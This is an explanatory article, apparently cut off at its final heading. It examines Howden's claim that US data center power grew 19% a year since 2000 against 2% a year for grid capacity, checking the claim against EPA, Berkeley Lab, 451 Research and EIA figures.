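# Howden's comparison of data center power growth (19% a year) with US grid growth (2% a year)

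## What did Howden compare, and who said what?

In November 2026 the press reported that, according to the insurance broker Howden, the power going to US data centers has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, and the capacity of the US electricity grid by 2% a year. Data centers are buildings full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. They need electricity day and night, and most take it from the same grid as homes and factories. Those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) need very large amounts. Headline writers summarized the two rates as some version of "ten times faster", adding to an existing debate about whether the grid can keep up with the AI industry.

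Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reported the rates in the business magazine Fortune on November 22. The article compares "power to data centers" with "U.S. grid capacity", which are different kinds of quantity. The first is electricity going to one type of customer. The second usually means the most that all the power plants on the grid could produce together. Howden compared how fast each had grown. The amounts are still far apart, with data centers taking about 5% of grid capacity in 2025.

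The article's wording for data center power varies. The text first refers to power "to" data centers and a sentence later to "use", while the headline says "demand". Demand and use can differ, because a developer still waiting for a grid connection has demand but no use. The headline is also in the present tense, which makes an average since 2000 read like the current pace. That average could equally reflect steady growth or slow years followed by a late surge.

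### An insurance broker's numbers

Howden is a broker, not an insurer. An insurer accepts a risk in return for a premium and pays out if the loss happens, while a broker acts for the client. It works out what cover a project needs, negotiates with insurers, and earns a fee or commission on the policies it arranges. For a large data center, much of the work is finding enough insurers. Some big commercial insurers will now cover a single data center risk up to a few billion dollars, according to S&P Global's *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*, but none can absorb the risks alone. So a broker or one of the insurers assembles a group that includes reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), and each member takes a share of the risk.

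On its sales page *Data centre insurance*, Howden says it is one of the world's ten largest brokers and advertises data center policies with limits of up to $5 billion. It lists a $1.6 billion insurance program for a very large data center in the southern United States, but notes that staff may have gained some of the listed experience at other employers. The firm also says its brokers oversee 275 gigawatts of generation and storage capacity worldwide. Howden therefore has customers in both the industries it compares, data centers and power. Stuart Adam, who heads natural resources at Howden US and has spoken to the trade press about the data center research, has led insurance strategy for power companies including NextEra Energy and Dominion Energy.

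A gap between data center growth and grid growth is good for this business. A developer waiting for power may want cover for the revenue it loses in the meantime, and one that builds its own power plant has a second large asset to insure. Willard (2026) reported on October 26, in *Sidecars and data centres key opportunity areas for HCMA in 2027*, that Jarad Madea, the chief executive of Howden's capital markets arm, sees data centers as one of the unit's main opportunities for the coming year.

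Howden's commercial interest is a good reason to want to see the underlying data before relying on the comparison, but it doesn't make the two rates wrong. Clients and insurers act on a broker's research, so Howden has some reason to get its numbers right. It has also been cautious about at least one estimate. Arshad reports that the firm considers its most dramatic figure, that data centers might need up to 58% of their power from off the grid by 2030, an unlikely outcome.

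### From Howden's report to the headlines

The comparison very probably comes from a Howden report called *Insuring the Data Centre Supercycle*, which reached the trade press two months before the growth rates made headlines. Rosanes (2026) described the report on September 15 in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*, an article for Insurance Business, a publication for people who sell insurance. The article began with Howden's comparison of the locations of operating US data centers with federal records of severe storms. Howden found that 20 locations accounted for about 80% of the data center floor space that severe tornadoes and hail had struck in ten years. The article then discussed the Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 on Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Willard (2026) published *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat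 risks* on the same day, covering Howden's case that investors outside the insurance industry could take on some of the natural disaster risk.

Rosanes reports that the data centers in those 20 locations earn roughly $16 billion a year, a figure Howden derived from data by 451 Research, a research business within S&P Global. 451 Research also forecasts electricity demand, so Howden may have taken its data center power figures from there too. But Rosanes credits 451 Research only with the revenue data, so the article doesn't establish that the 19% came from there.

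Lisay (2026) presented the growth comparison to readers of Insurance Business on November 12, in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold*. According to the article's summary, slow grid growth pushes data center operators toward generating power on site, which creates new risks and gaps in their insurance cover. The link to the September report is inferred from one phrase among the article's keywords, "Howden data center supercycle report", which matches the report's title closely enough to make the inference fairly safe.

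TechRadar, a technology news site, published *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* on November 12, the same day as Howden's analysis. The shared date, the factor of ten and the 2030 horizon suggest that the article is based on that analysis. However, it opens with the claim that demand exceeds supply tenfold, which confuses growth rates with amounts.

Fortune published its article ten days later. Arshad credits the rates to Howden but links to Lisay's article rather than to anything Howden published. Arshad may also have seen the report, but judging by the citation, the best-known version of the comparison is a general magazine's account of a trade publication's account of a broker's analysis. The articles do not independently confirm one another, because an error in the first or an ambiguity in Howden's own wording could have passed into the rest.

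Several searches did not find Howden's report, so press coverage is the only available record of the comparison. The report's charts, definitions and source notes would answer most of the questions about the two rates, starting with what Howden counted as power to data centers.

### Whose phrase is "mismatch in timing"?

The phrase quoted in Fortune's headline comes from Rob Gramlich, the president of Grid Strategies, a consulting firm that specializes in the electricity grid. A reader could easily attribute it to Howden, because the full headline puts it right next to the two growth rates. In the body of the article, Arshad attributes it to Gramlich, quoting an interview he gave Fortune in September. The interview Arshad links to is dated September 3, twelve days before Rosanes wrote about Howden's report and ten weeks before Lisay wrote about the growth rates, so Gramlich was evidently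 not commenting on Howden's figures as the press reported them.

Gramlich was also making a different point, that data centers want power sooner than the grid can expand to provide it. He told Fortune that the grid has thousands of connected parts that have to work together, and that planning an addition can take years. He added that utilities had lost the habit of building after about 25 years in which demand for power hardly grew.

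That claim is about waiting times, while Howden's is about growth since 2000, and either could be true without the other. A slow-growing grid can connect a new customer quickly if it has spare capacity in the right place, and customers can wait for a particular substation even when the grid as a whole is growing fast. Gramlich's account could also explain part of the 2%, since utilities facing flat demand had little reason to build faster.

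The idea was circulating in the insurance trade before Gramlich's interview. By April 2026, Howden's rival Marsh had a page online, *powering the data surge*, that lists a "timeline mismatch" first among the causes of the power shortage for data centers.

Shortly after Howden's estimates, Arshad's article cites a projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, that data centers could use as much as 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 1.9% in 2018. Howden's 5% for 2025 can't be placed between those two figures as part of the same trend, because it is a share of what the grid could produce at one moment, while the laboratory's percentages are shares of the electricity the country uses over a year.

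### Power, energy, capacity, load and growth

Power is the rate at which something uses or produces electricity at a given moment. The unit for large amounts is the gigawatt (GW), which is a thousand megawatts. Energy is the total used or produced over time, and the unit for a country or an industry is the terawatt-hour (TWh). A data center that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh.

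Forecasts for US data centers can be for power or energy, and the two are easy to confuse. S&P Global (2025) expected demand to reach 134.4 GW in 2030, excluding data centers that companies other than the technology giants own for their own use. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts 728 TWh for the same year, which is an average draw of about 83 GW. The two forecasts may differ in what they include and in when S&P Global made them. A figure in gigawatts may also describe the highest demand that the grid has to be ready for, and data centers do not run at their highest demand all year. A growth rate for power and a growth rate for energy can differ even when both describe the same data centers.

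Grid capacity is the most power, in gigawatts, that all the generators connected to the grid can produce together. A region with fifty 1 GW power plants has a capacity of 50 GW, even when they are producing only 20 GW on a mild night. If the region adds another 1 GW plant and closes none, its capacity grows by 2%. A new power line doesn't increase capacity, even if it brings electricity to a town that was short of it.

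Load means electricity demand on the grid. If a town's homes and shops draw 300 megawatts on a summer evening and a nearby data center draws 100, the load is 400 megawatts. Utilities also call the customer a load, so the data center is "a 100-megawatt load". If its owner installs gas turbines on site to supply 60 megawatts, the data center consumes as much as before, but the load on the grid falls to 340 megawatts. Data centers' power consumption can therefore exceed their load on the grid, and the gap grows as more operators generate their own power.

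The last term is the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would take a quantity from its first value to its last. To calculate it over *n* years, divide the last value by the first, take the *n*th root, and subtract 1:

growth rate = (last value ÷ first value)^(1/*n*) − 1

A quantity that rises from 100 to 121 in two years has a compound annual growth rate of 10%, since 100 × 1.10 × 1.10 = 121. The rate is still 10% if all the growth came in the second year, because the formula doesn't use the values in between.

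Arshad writes only that power to data centers rose by "an average of" 19% a year. This most likely means a compound rate, the normal way to express growth over such a long period, but the average could have been calculated another way. The method can change the figure considerably. In S&P Global's report, for example, US data centers use 366 TWh in 2025 and 728 TWh in 2030, which is compound growth of 14.7% a year. Dividing the total increase of 99% by five gives 19.8%, which would badly overstate the growth if compounded.

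Arshad reports the two growth rates and a starting year, but not the gigawatts or terawatt-hours at the start and end of the period. Readers would need those two values and the number of years to check the calculation.

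## Which data could give 19% a year since 2000?

If Howden's 19% is a compound annual rate for 2000 to 2025, the data behind it must show about a 77-fold increase over those 25 years. The press coverage gives no source for the 19%, but candidate sources can be checked against this multiple.

### Working back from 2025

The best candidate for the final value is a count by 451 Research, the S&P Global business whose revenue data Howden used elsewhere in its report. According to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026), the grid supplied about 64.4 GW to US data centers in 2025. That was 25% more than in 2024 and nearly three times the 2020 level. The count covers hyperscale data centers (the very large ones that companies like Google and Amazon run), data centers that operators lease to other companies, and cryptocurrency mining.

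Other figures from Howden fit this count well. The 5% of grid capacity that Arshad reports for 2025 is 65 GW on a grid of roughly 1,300 GW. The firm's 2030 estimate, in which 110 GW would be 58% of data centers' power, implies a total of about 190 GW, close to 451 Research's forecast of 183.2 GW. An estimate of energy use fits less well. The 7% share of national electricity use in The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* is roughly 300 TWh a year, which is an average draw of about 34 GW, or less than 3% of grid capacity. So Howden probably took its recent data center figures from 451 Research, although it may have used another source for the early years, since S&P Global's article goes back only to 2020.

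Dividing 64.4 GW by 77 gives a starting value of about 0.83 GW in 2000. Howden's 19% is presumably rounded, and any rate between 18.5% and 19.5% would put the starting value between 0.75 and 0.92 GW. An older edition of the data would change little, since in June 2025 451 Research expected 58 GW by the end of that year, which would imply 0.75 GW in 2000.

The main official estimate for 2000 comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2007 *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, which put the energy use of servers and data centers at about 28 TWh. That is an average draw of 3.2 GW, nearly four times the 0.83 GW starting value that 19% growth requires.

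The EPA estimated that data centers used 28 TWh in 2000. If their use had grown 19% a year from there, they would have used about 2,200 TWh in 2025, around half of all the electricity the United States uses.

### Official estimates since 2000

Nobody meters all US data centers together, so the official figures come from models. The EPA started with the number of servers in operation and the typical power draw of each type, then added data storage and network equipment. It assumed that cooling and power equipment used as much electricity as the computers. The estimate covered servers in companies' back rooms and closets as well as in large dedicated buildings.

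By this method, use rose from 28 TWh in 2000 to 61 TWh in 2006, or 14% a year. That is well below 19%, even though businesses were moving online and buying large numbers of cheap servers in those years.

Growth then almost stopped. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had worked on the EPA report, estimated in its 2016 *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data center electricity use had risen by nearly 90% between 2000 and 2005, by 24% between 2005 and 2010, and by only about 4% between 2010 and 2014, when it reached 70 TWh. Demand for computing was still rising quickly, but operators were running more work on each server and using less energy for cooling. Work was also moving from small server rooms to large data centers that wasted less electricity. The laboratory expected use to reach only about 73 TWh in 2020.

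Its next report, the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, described a very different period, in which use rose from 58 TWh in 2014 to 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. The laboratory put growth at about 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023, and both rates match the energy figures. Growth sped up mainly because more servers had the specialized chips that AI needs, and these servers draw far more power than ordinary ones.

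Data centers' share of national electricity use gives the same result for the later years. It rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023. Total US electricity use barely changed over that period, so data centers' own use grew about 18% a year. The Deep Dive describes the 2023 figure as the laboratory's most recent comprehensive count.

The table sets these estimates beside the 451 Research figures. The growth rates are calculated from the values shown.

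| Period | Measure and source | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Energy, EPA | 28 to 61 TWh | 14% |
| 2005–2010 | Energy, Berkeley Lab (2016) | up 24% | 4% |
| 2010–2014 | Energy, Berkeley Lab (2016) | up 4% | 1% |
| 2014–2018 | Energy, Berkeley Lab (2024) | 58 to 76 TWh | 7% |
| 2018–2023 | Energy, Berkeley Lab (2024) | 76 to 176 TWh | 18% |
| 2020–2025 | Grid power, S&P Global | about 22 to 64 GW | just under 25% |
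| 2000–2023 | Energy, EPA, then Berkeley Lab (2024) | 28 to 176 TWh | 8% |
| 2000–2025 | Energy, EPA, then The Deep Dive | 28 to about 300 TWh | 10% |

The last two rows combine estimates from different models, so they are approximate. Even Berkeley Lab's own estimates of use in 2014 differ, from 70 TWh in its first report to 58 TWh in its second. Over 25 years, though, a difference of that size changes the growth rate by less than one percentage point.

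The larger uncertainty is about current electricity use. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from a research institute that works closely with electric utilities, estimates that data centers use 4% to 5% of US electricity today, while The Deep Dive puts the share at 7%. If these shares are applied to 2025, average growth from the EPA's 28 TWh is 7% to 8% a year using EPRI's figures and about 10% using The Deep Dive's. Although the highest share is nearly twice the lowest, none brings average growth close to 19%.

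On the official estimates, 19% fits only the years since about 2018. It is too low for the most recent years in the 451 Research data, which show growth of 25% in 2025. S&P Global reported forecasts for 2026 of 27.7% growth in Virginia, the state with the most data center demand, and 35.9% in Texas. Fortune's present-tense headline may therefore understate the current pace, even though 19% looks too high as an average since 2000.

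### Could the averaging method explain it?

Howden may have taken the ordinary average of the yearly growth rates, which is higher than the compound rate unless growth is the same every year. Suppose a data center company uses 100 megawatts, and its power use grows by 50% in the first year, not at all in the second and by 10% in the third. The three rates average 20%, but the company ends up using 165 megawatts, which is compound growth of 18.2% a year.

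Averaging the official growth rates for 2000 to 2023, with each period's rate applied to every year in it, gives 9.3%, while compounding them gives 9.1%. That difference is much too small to explain Howden's figure. Growth within those periods was surely less smooth than this assumes, but for a compound rate of 10% to correspond to an ordinary average of 19%, yearly growth would have to swing by something like 45 percentage points around its average. Nothing in the official estimates suggests that data centers grew that unevenly, for example by doubling in some years and shrinking in others.

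The cruder method of dividing the total percentage increase by the number of years gives 19% a year if the final value is 5.75 times the first. Starting from the EPA's 28 TWh, the final value would be about 162 TWh in 2025, or roughly 4% of US electricity, the lower end of EPRI's range. The match is probably a coincidence, because a figure that low would put data centers at between 1% and 2% of grid capacity in 2025, and Howden reported 5%. With the EPA's 3.2 GW as the first value and 64.4 GW as the final one, the same method gives 76% a year.

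The period from 2000 to 2025 includes 26 calendar years but only 25 years of growth. Using 26 instead of 25 would change a 19% annual rate by less than one percentage point.

### Could the data start later than 2000?

The grid data might begin in 2000 and the data center data several years later. If a chart showed both lines under one heading, a journalist summarizing it could apply "since 2000" to both. Data center growth was slow for much of the 2000s and early 2010s, so leaving those years out raises the average growth rate considerably.

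Going from Berkeley Lab's 58 TWh in 2014 to the roughly 300 TWh in 2025 implied by The Deep Dive's share gives about 16% a year, much closer to Howden's rate. But some of that growth probably comes from switching sources. Berkeley Lab puts data center use at 176 TWh in 2023, which gives only 13% a year from 2014. Reaching 300 TWh two years later would take about 31% growth a year, more than the 25% that 451 Research counted for 2025.

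If Howden used a single source, the data would have to start in about 2018 for the rate to approach 19%. Describing a rate for so few years as an average since 2000 would be a serious error, and nothing in the coverage suggests that Howden made it. A start in the early or middle 2010s seems more plausible, but on these figures the average would then be below 19%, even if Howden had joined two sets of data that don't match.

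### Could "power" mean rated capacity?

The 64.4 GW is probably not data centers' average power use. Using that much power all year would consume 564 TWh, nearly twice the roughly 300 TWh that The Deep Dive's share implies. Timing may explain part of the difference, because a year-end total is higher than the year's average when growth is fast. But if the total rose steadily from about 51.5 GW to 64.4 GW, it averaged 58 GW, which would still mean 508 TWh.

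Virginia's forecast can also be checked against the state's electricity sales. The forecast of 16.6 GW for 2026, after growth of 27.7%, implies 13 GW in 2025. Data centers drawing 13 GW constantly would use 114 TWh a year. Arshad reports that 59% of the electricity sold in Virginia goes to commercial customers, including data centers. The state's total sales are roughly 150 TWh a year, so all its commercial customers together buy about 90 TWh, which is less than the 114 TWh implied for data centers alone.

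The gigawatts more likely describe the power that data centers are built or connected to use. Operators rarely use all of it, because they install equipment in stages, keep some capacity in reserve for failures, and run many servers below full load. A new building with a 100-megawatt connection may draw 40 megawatts in its first year, but a count of rated capacity would include all 100 at once.

If Howden compared average use at the start of the period with rated capacity at the end, growth could look faster, but not by enough to produce 19% a year. Going from the EPA's average of 3.2 GW to 451 Research's 64.4 GW gives 12.7% a year. Data centers can't use more power on average than they are built to use, so those in the EPA's estimate must have had a combined capacity of at least 3.2 GW in 2000, and probably much more. Using rated capacity for both years would therefore give an even lower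 rate.

To get from there to 0.83 GW, most of the data centers in the EPA's estimate have to be left out.

### Could company server rooms be missing?

S&P Global's description of the 451 Research count mentions hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining data centers but not the ones that ordinary companies run for themselves. Leaving these out would affect the 2000 figure much more than the 2025 figure, because banks, hospitals and manufacturers mostly kept their own servers in 2000, often in a room of the office building. Amazon began renting out computing power on a large scale only in 2006, and Bitcoin mining began in 2009.

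If the types of data center that 451 Research counts made up a quarter of the EPA's total in 2000, they drew about 0.8 GW, and growth from there to 64.4 GW is 19% a year. There is no direct evidence for that share. The right share may be smaller, because the 64.4 GW is probably rated capacity, while the EPA's total is average draw. If those data centers used half their rated capacity, 0.83 GW of capacity would mean an average draw of about 0.4 GW, an eighth of the EPA's total. Either share is plausible, because businesses rented little computing from others at the time.

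The growth rate depends heavily on what the first year's figure includes. Over 25 years, halving the starting value while leaving the final value unchanged adds about three percentage points to the annual rate. Leaving out three quarters of the power used in 2000, but none of the power used in 2025, raises the rate from 12.7% to 19%.

More recent growth rates are consistent with this explanation. Berkeley Lab, whose estimates include company server rooms, found growth of 18% a year from 2018 to 2023, while the narrower 451 Research count grew almost 25% a year from 2020 to 2025. But the later period includes two more years of the AI boom. Crypto mining also raised the 451 Research figures after 2021, when China banned it and many miners moved to the United States.

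The most likely explanation for the 19% is that Howden's data leaves out server rooms, because the other explanations either give a much lower rate or require a substantial mistake by Howden. A broker interested in large insurable buildings would have little reason to count the servers in a dentist's office, and counting only commercial data centers is a reasonable way to describe that industry.

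A count of the power used by commercial data centers can overstate how much new demand the grid has had to meet. Suppose a bank shuts down a server room that draws 1 megawatt and moves the machines to a leased data center. The grid supplies the same amount of electricity as before, but the count rises by 1 megawatt. Companies have moved a great deal of computing this way since 2000, so some of the 19% annual growth was probably existing demand that moved into buildings the count includes.

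## What does the grid's 2% a year count?

The 2% is much easier to reproduce than the 19%. The *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) lists the combined capacity of the country's power plants as 811.7 GW at the end of 2000 and 1,279.2 GW at the end of 2025. That is an increase of 58% in 25 years, or 1.8% a year, which rounds to Howden's figure. By April 2026 capacity had reached 1,297.4 GW, and ending the period there gives 1.9%.

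The press coverage doesn't name Howden's source for the grid either. Howden probably used this series or one close to it, since most counts of US power plants draw on reports plant owners file with EIA.

### What is in the total

EIA measures a power plant's capacity in three ways. Nameplate capacity is the maximum output rated by the manufacturer. Net summer capacity is the most the plant can deliver in hot weather after powering its own equipment, and net winter capacity is the same for cold weather. The two differ because many plants produce less when the air or their cooling water is warm. In EIA's *Existing Capacity by Producer Type, 2024*, the same plants total 1,324.7 GW by nameplate capacity, 1,272.6 GW in winter and 1,230.4 GW in summer. EIA uses the summer figure in most of its reports, including the series above.

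The total covers plants of at least 1 megawatt, which leaves out most rooftop solar. EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* lists 59.5 GW of these small solar systems at the end of 2025. There were almost none in 2000, so including them would raise the growth rate to 2.0%. The total includes batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. Without them the rate is 1.7%.

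The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, gives a nameplate total of 1,370 GW for 2025 in *America's Electricity Generation Capacity* (Tillmann 2026). This total excludes batteries but includes the US territories and mothballed plants that could return to service. Even the mismatched comparison of this nameplate total with EIA's summer figure for 2000 gives growth of only 2.1% a year, so Howden's 2% is reliable.

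EIA's capacity total includes some on-site generation, so "grid capacity" is a slightly imprecise name for it. About 32 GW of the 2024 total belonged to factories and other businesses, many of which use much of the electricity themselves.

The power plants changed far more than you would expect from the growth rate. The table shows summer capacity at the end of each year. The last column gives the capacity factor for 2025, which is the electricity plants produced as a share of what they would have produced at full output all year. This column combines the capacity series with the output figures in EIA's *Total Electric Power Industry Summary Statistics, 2025 and 2024*.

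| Source | 2000 (GW) | 2025 (GW) | Change (GW) | Capacity factor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 219.6 | 512.1 | +292.5 | 41% |
| Coal | 315.1 | 169.8 | −145.3 | 49% |
| Wind | 2.4 | 158.3 | +155.9 | 34% |
| Solar | 0.4 | 151.2 | +150.8 | 25% |
| Nuclear | 97.9 | 96.9 | −1.0 | 93% |
| Hydroelectric | 79.4 | 79.9 | +0.5 | 34% |
| Batteries | none listed | 42.8 | +42.8 | not applicable |
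| Petroleum | 61.8 | 28.1 | −33.7 | 8% |
| Total, including others | 811.7 | 1,279.2 | +467.5 | 40% |

The total is a net figure, so a new plant that replaces an old one of the same size adds nothing to it. Tillmann counts 315 GW of new generators and 47 GW of new batteries from 2017 to 2025. That is about 40 GW a year, or more than 3% of existing capacity. EIA's total rose by only 205 GW over those nine years, largely because owners were closing coal plants.

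A gigawatt of capacity also counts the same whatever produces it. At 2025 capacity factors, 1 GW of nuclear yields about 8.1 TWh a year and 1 GW of solar about 2.2 TWh. From 2020 to 2025, total capacity grew by 163.5 GW. Fossil fuel capacity shrank by nearly 20 GW, while solar, wind and batteries together grew by more than the total, so electricity production could not grow as fast as capacity.

The total doesn't depend on location either. A new solar farm in Texas adds to US capacity but provides almost no power to a data center in Virginia, because Texas has its own grid with few connections to the rest of the country. The total also leaves out power lines and substations, which could be at their limit in one county while generators sit idle in the next.

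### How capacity can rise while dependable supply falls

Grid planners worry most about the hours when demand comes closest to exceeding supply, such as a summer evening after sunset or a freezing winter morning. They credit each plant with only the capacity they expect to be available in those hours, which is called its accredited capacity. A gas plant gets less than full credit because it may break down or run short of fuel. Solar gets much less because many of the hours planners worry about are dark. A battery's credit depends on how long it can run before it is empty.

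Suppose a region has 40 GW of coal and gas plants, which its planners credit at 80%. The owners close 4 GW of coal, and developers build 6 GW of solar and 1 GW of batteries. The percentages are invented, and real ones vary by region and year.

| Step | Nameplate capacity (GW) | Credit | Accredited capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and gas at the start | 40 | 80% | 32.0 |
| Coal closed | −4 | 80% | −3.2 |
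| Solar added | +6 | 20% | +1.2 |
| Batteries added | +1 | 60% | +0.6 |
| End | 43 | | 30.6 |

Nameplate capacity rises by 7.5%, but accredited capacity falls by 4.4%. The region can produce more power than before on a sunny afternoon but has less dependable power on a winter evening, when a new data center would use as much as it does at noon.

This may not have happened nationally. If the invented percentages applied to the whole country, with wind at 20% like solar, the changes from 2020 to 2025 would have added about 38 GW of accredited capacity, much of it from batteries. That is less than a quarter of the growth in the official total.

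Planners need to know how much a whole set of plants is likely to deliver. Solar panels add to that total on hot afternoons, when air conditioners are running, even though no solar farm can guarantee its output alone. Some critics of renewable energy still give wind and solar no credit at all. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, argues that neither is "firm capacity", an EIA term for power that a supplier guarantees even in bad conditions.

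### Did the grid grow slowly because demand did?

Total electricity use has grown even more slowly than capacity. Suppliers sold about 3,420 TWh to US customers in 2000 and 4,080 TWh in 2025, an increase of 0.7% a year. Gramlich's account suggests that utilities built little because demand was nearly flat. If so, the 2% reflects how much new capacity the country needed rather than how much it could build.

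The growth rates below, which cover a longer period and come from the same EIA series, support this. The series covered only electric utilities until 1988, so part of the growth it shows between 1980 and 2000 comes from wider coverage.

| Period | Capacity at start and end (GW) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 69.2 to 167.1 | 9.2% |
| 1960–1970 | 167.1 to 336.4 | 7.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 336.4 to 578.6 | 5.6% |
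| 1980–2000 | 578.6 to 811.7 | 1.7% |
| 2000–2005 | 811.7 to 978.0 | 3.8% |
| 2005–2010 | 978.0 to 1,039.1 | 1.2% |
| 2010–2020 | 1,039.1 to 1,115.7 | 0.7% |
| 2020–2025 | 1,115.7 to 1,279.2 | 2.8% |

From 1950 to 1975, capacity grew by about 8% a year. Americans were buying refrigerators, air conditioners and electric heating, and electricity sales rose about sixfold. Utilities built to meet that demand, and they slowed down when demand grew more slowly. This history shows that 2% is not a natural rate of growth for the grid, though the early rates were high partly because the grid was small. Growth of 9% in 1950 added about 6 GW, which is 0.5% of today's capacity.

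From 2000 to 2005, capacity grew by 3.8% a year, much faster than electricity use, and nearly all of the increase was natural gas. In 2002 alone, developers added 58 GW, 57 GW of it gas, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems (2025). Developers, many of them in newly competitive electricity markets, were building for the demand and profits they expected, and they built too much. The surplus is one reason the country needed so few new plants in the following years.

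Utilities also usually forecast more growth than they got. Das, Koomey and Schmidt (2025) found this in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, which compared past forecasts with actual generation for 14 utilities and grid operators that produce about three quarters of US electricity. Generation rose slowly from 2009 to 2023. The chipmaker Nvidia, which paid for the study, has an interest in showing that data centers are not straining the grid, but the figures come from the utilities' own federal filings. These figures make it unlikely that slow construction held back national demand in those years, although it may have done so in particular places.

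Capacity grew more than twice as fast as electricity use, partly because of the early gas boom and partly because of the move to wind and solar, which need more capacity to produce the same amount of electricity. A state that replaces a coal plant with solar farms may need several times the capacity even if its customers use no more electricity. EIA attributes the growth of wind and solar mainly to falling costs, government incentives and state rules requiring renewable power.

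The 2% therefore roughly reflects past need, though overbuilding and the change in technology made it larger. It is already out of date as a measure of how fast the grid can grow.

### What developers are adding now

Developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Solar made up more than half of that, at 27.2 GW, and batteries another 15 GW. Owners retired 4.6 GW, for a net gain of about 48 GW. The monthly series shows a slightly larger gain of 50.4 GW, probably because EIA also revises the ratings of existing plants. By that series, capacity grew 4.1% in 2025, more than twice the average since 2000.

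Some of this growth came from keeping old plants open. EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026) reported that owners had planned to retire 12.3 GW in 2025. The Department of Energy then issued emergency orders that kept several large coal plants running, and the owners of some other plants postponed closures themselves. The orders last up to 90 days, but the department can renew them, as it did for the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. If all the planned closures had gone ahead, the net gain would have been about 41 GW.

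Developers told EIA that they planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026. The plans were for 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas. Owners planned to retire nearly 11 GW, so the net gain would be about 75 GW, or 5.9%.

The final figure may well be lower, because developers added 11 GW less in 2025 than the 64 GW they still expected partway through that year. Capacity rose by 18.2 GW in the first four months of 2026, compared with 13.4 GW in the same months of 2025, but most of the year's planned additions were still to come. Lewis (2026), in *EIA: 83 GW of renewables and storage coming in 12 months*, reported that developers planned 82.7 GW of renewables and batteries for the year after July 2026, while fossil fuel and nuclear capacity would shrink by 1.4 GW.

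Growth of 5.9% in capacity would increase generation by less than 5.9%. At 2025 capacity factors, the solar, wind and gas plants planned for 2026 would produce about 150 TWh a year, or 3.5% of US generation, before subtracting what the retiring plants produced. The mix may shift in the coming years. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, looked at all the plants developers have planned, including those due after 2026, and found that planned gas capacity was comparable to planned solar and wind capacity after adjusting for capacity factors.

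### Getting more from existing plants

US power plants produced 4,425 TWh in 2025, an average of 505 GW from a total capacity of more than 1,200 GW. Much of the gap is unavoidable, because the sun sets, the wind drops and every plant needs maintenance. But many gas and coal plants could run for more hours than they do. Grid operators generally use the cheapest plants first and start others as demand rises. Some plants, known as peakers, run mainly when air conditioning pushes demand to its highest, so they typically produce less than 15% of their maximum over a year.

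Power plants can supply new customers by running during these unused hours, without any increase in capacity. If a 1 GW gas plant raises its capacity factor from 40% to 50%, it produces an extra 0.876 TWh a year, which is exactly what a data center drawing a constant 100 MW uses. The country's generation grows that year, but its capacity growth rate is zero.

Something similar happened on a large scale in 2025, when coal plants produced 83 TWh (12.7%) more than in 2024 even though coal capacity fell by more than 4 GW. The increase was nearly half of what Berkeley Lab estimated all US data centers used in 2023. Not all of it served new demand, since gas plants produced 59 TWh less, but it shows how much more an aging and shrinking set of plants can produce when operators call on it.

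*The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, models what would happen if data centers needed more power than the firm had previously assumed. In the baseline, data center demand nearly doubles from 2024 to 2030, reaching 10% of US generation. The higher case raises the annual growth rate of that demand by 30%, so a rate of 10% a year, for example, becomes 13%, and data centers need 14% of US generation in 2030. Rhodium ran both cases under three sets of assumptions about fuel prices and the cost of clean energy.

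The additional demand led to very little new capacity by 2030. Existing gas and coal plants ran more and met 55% to 85% of the additional demand, depending on the assumptions. New solar farms and other sources supplied the rest. On these results, grid capacity would grow at almost the same rate up to 2030 under two very different paths for data center demand.

Existing plants would need to run only a little more. The gap between 10% and 14% of US generation is roughly 200 TWh, of which they would supply about 110 to 170 TWh. Today's gas and coal plants could produce that amount by raising their average capacity factor by two to three percentage points.

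The model's finding about new capacity partly results from its assumptions. Carter and colleagues included a shortage of gas turbines and delays in connecting new plants to the grid, which left developers little room to respond before 2030. If manufacturers expand faster than expected, more new plants could open. With five more years, the model does add capacity, mostly solar and wind if clean energy is cheap, and mostly gas if clean energy is expensive and gas is cheap.

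Rhodium's finding about gas and coal is consistent with EIA's latest forecast, because the finding concerns only demand above Rhodium's baseline. In that baseline, new clean power plants meet all the growth in demand up to 2030. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in November, forecasts that generation by the power industry will grow by 2.7% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027. Walton (2026), in *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by renewables*, reports that EIA expects renewables to cover most of the growth. Coal output fell by 10.2% in the first seven months of 2026, according to Lewis.

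Spare hours come only at certain times. A gas plant that stands idle on a mild April night may already be running at full output on the hottest afternoon in July, and a data center needs power at both times. So the grid can have plenty of spare energy over a year and still be short of capacity for a few dozen hours, unless the data center can cut its use or switch to its own generators during those hours. Running old plants harder also burns more fuel and causes more pollution, and it helps only customers that the power lines can reach.

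## What does "ten times faster" show?

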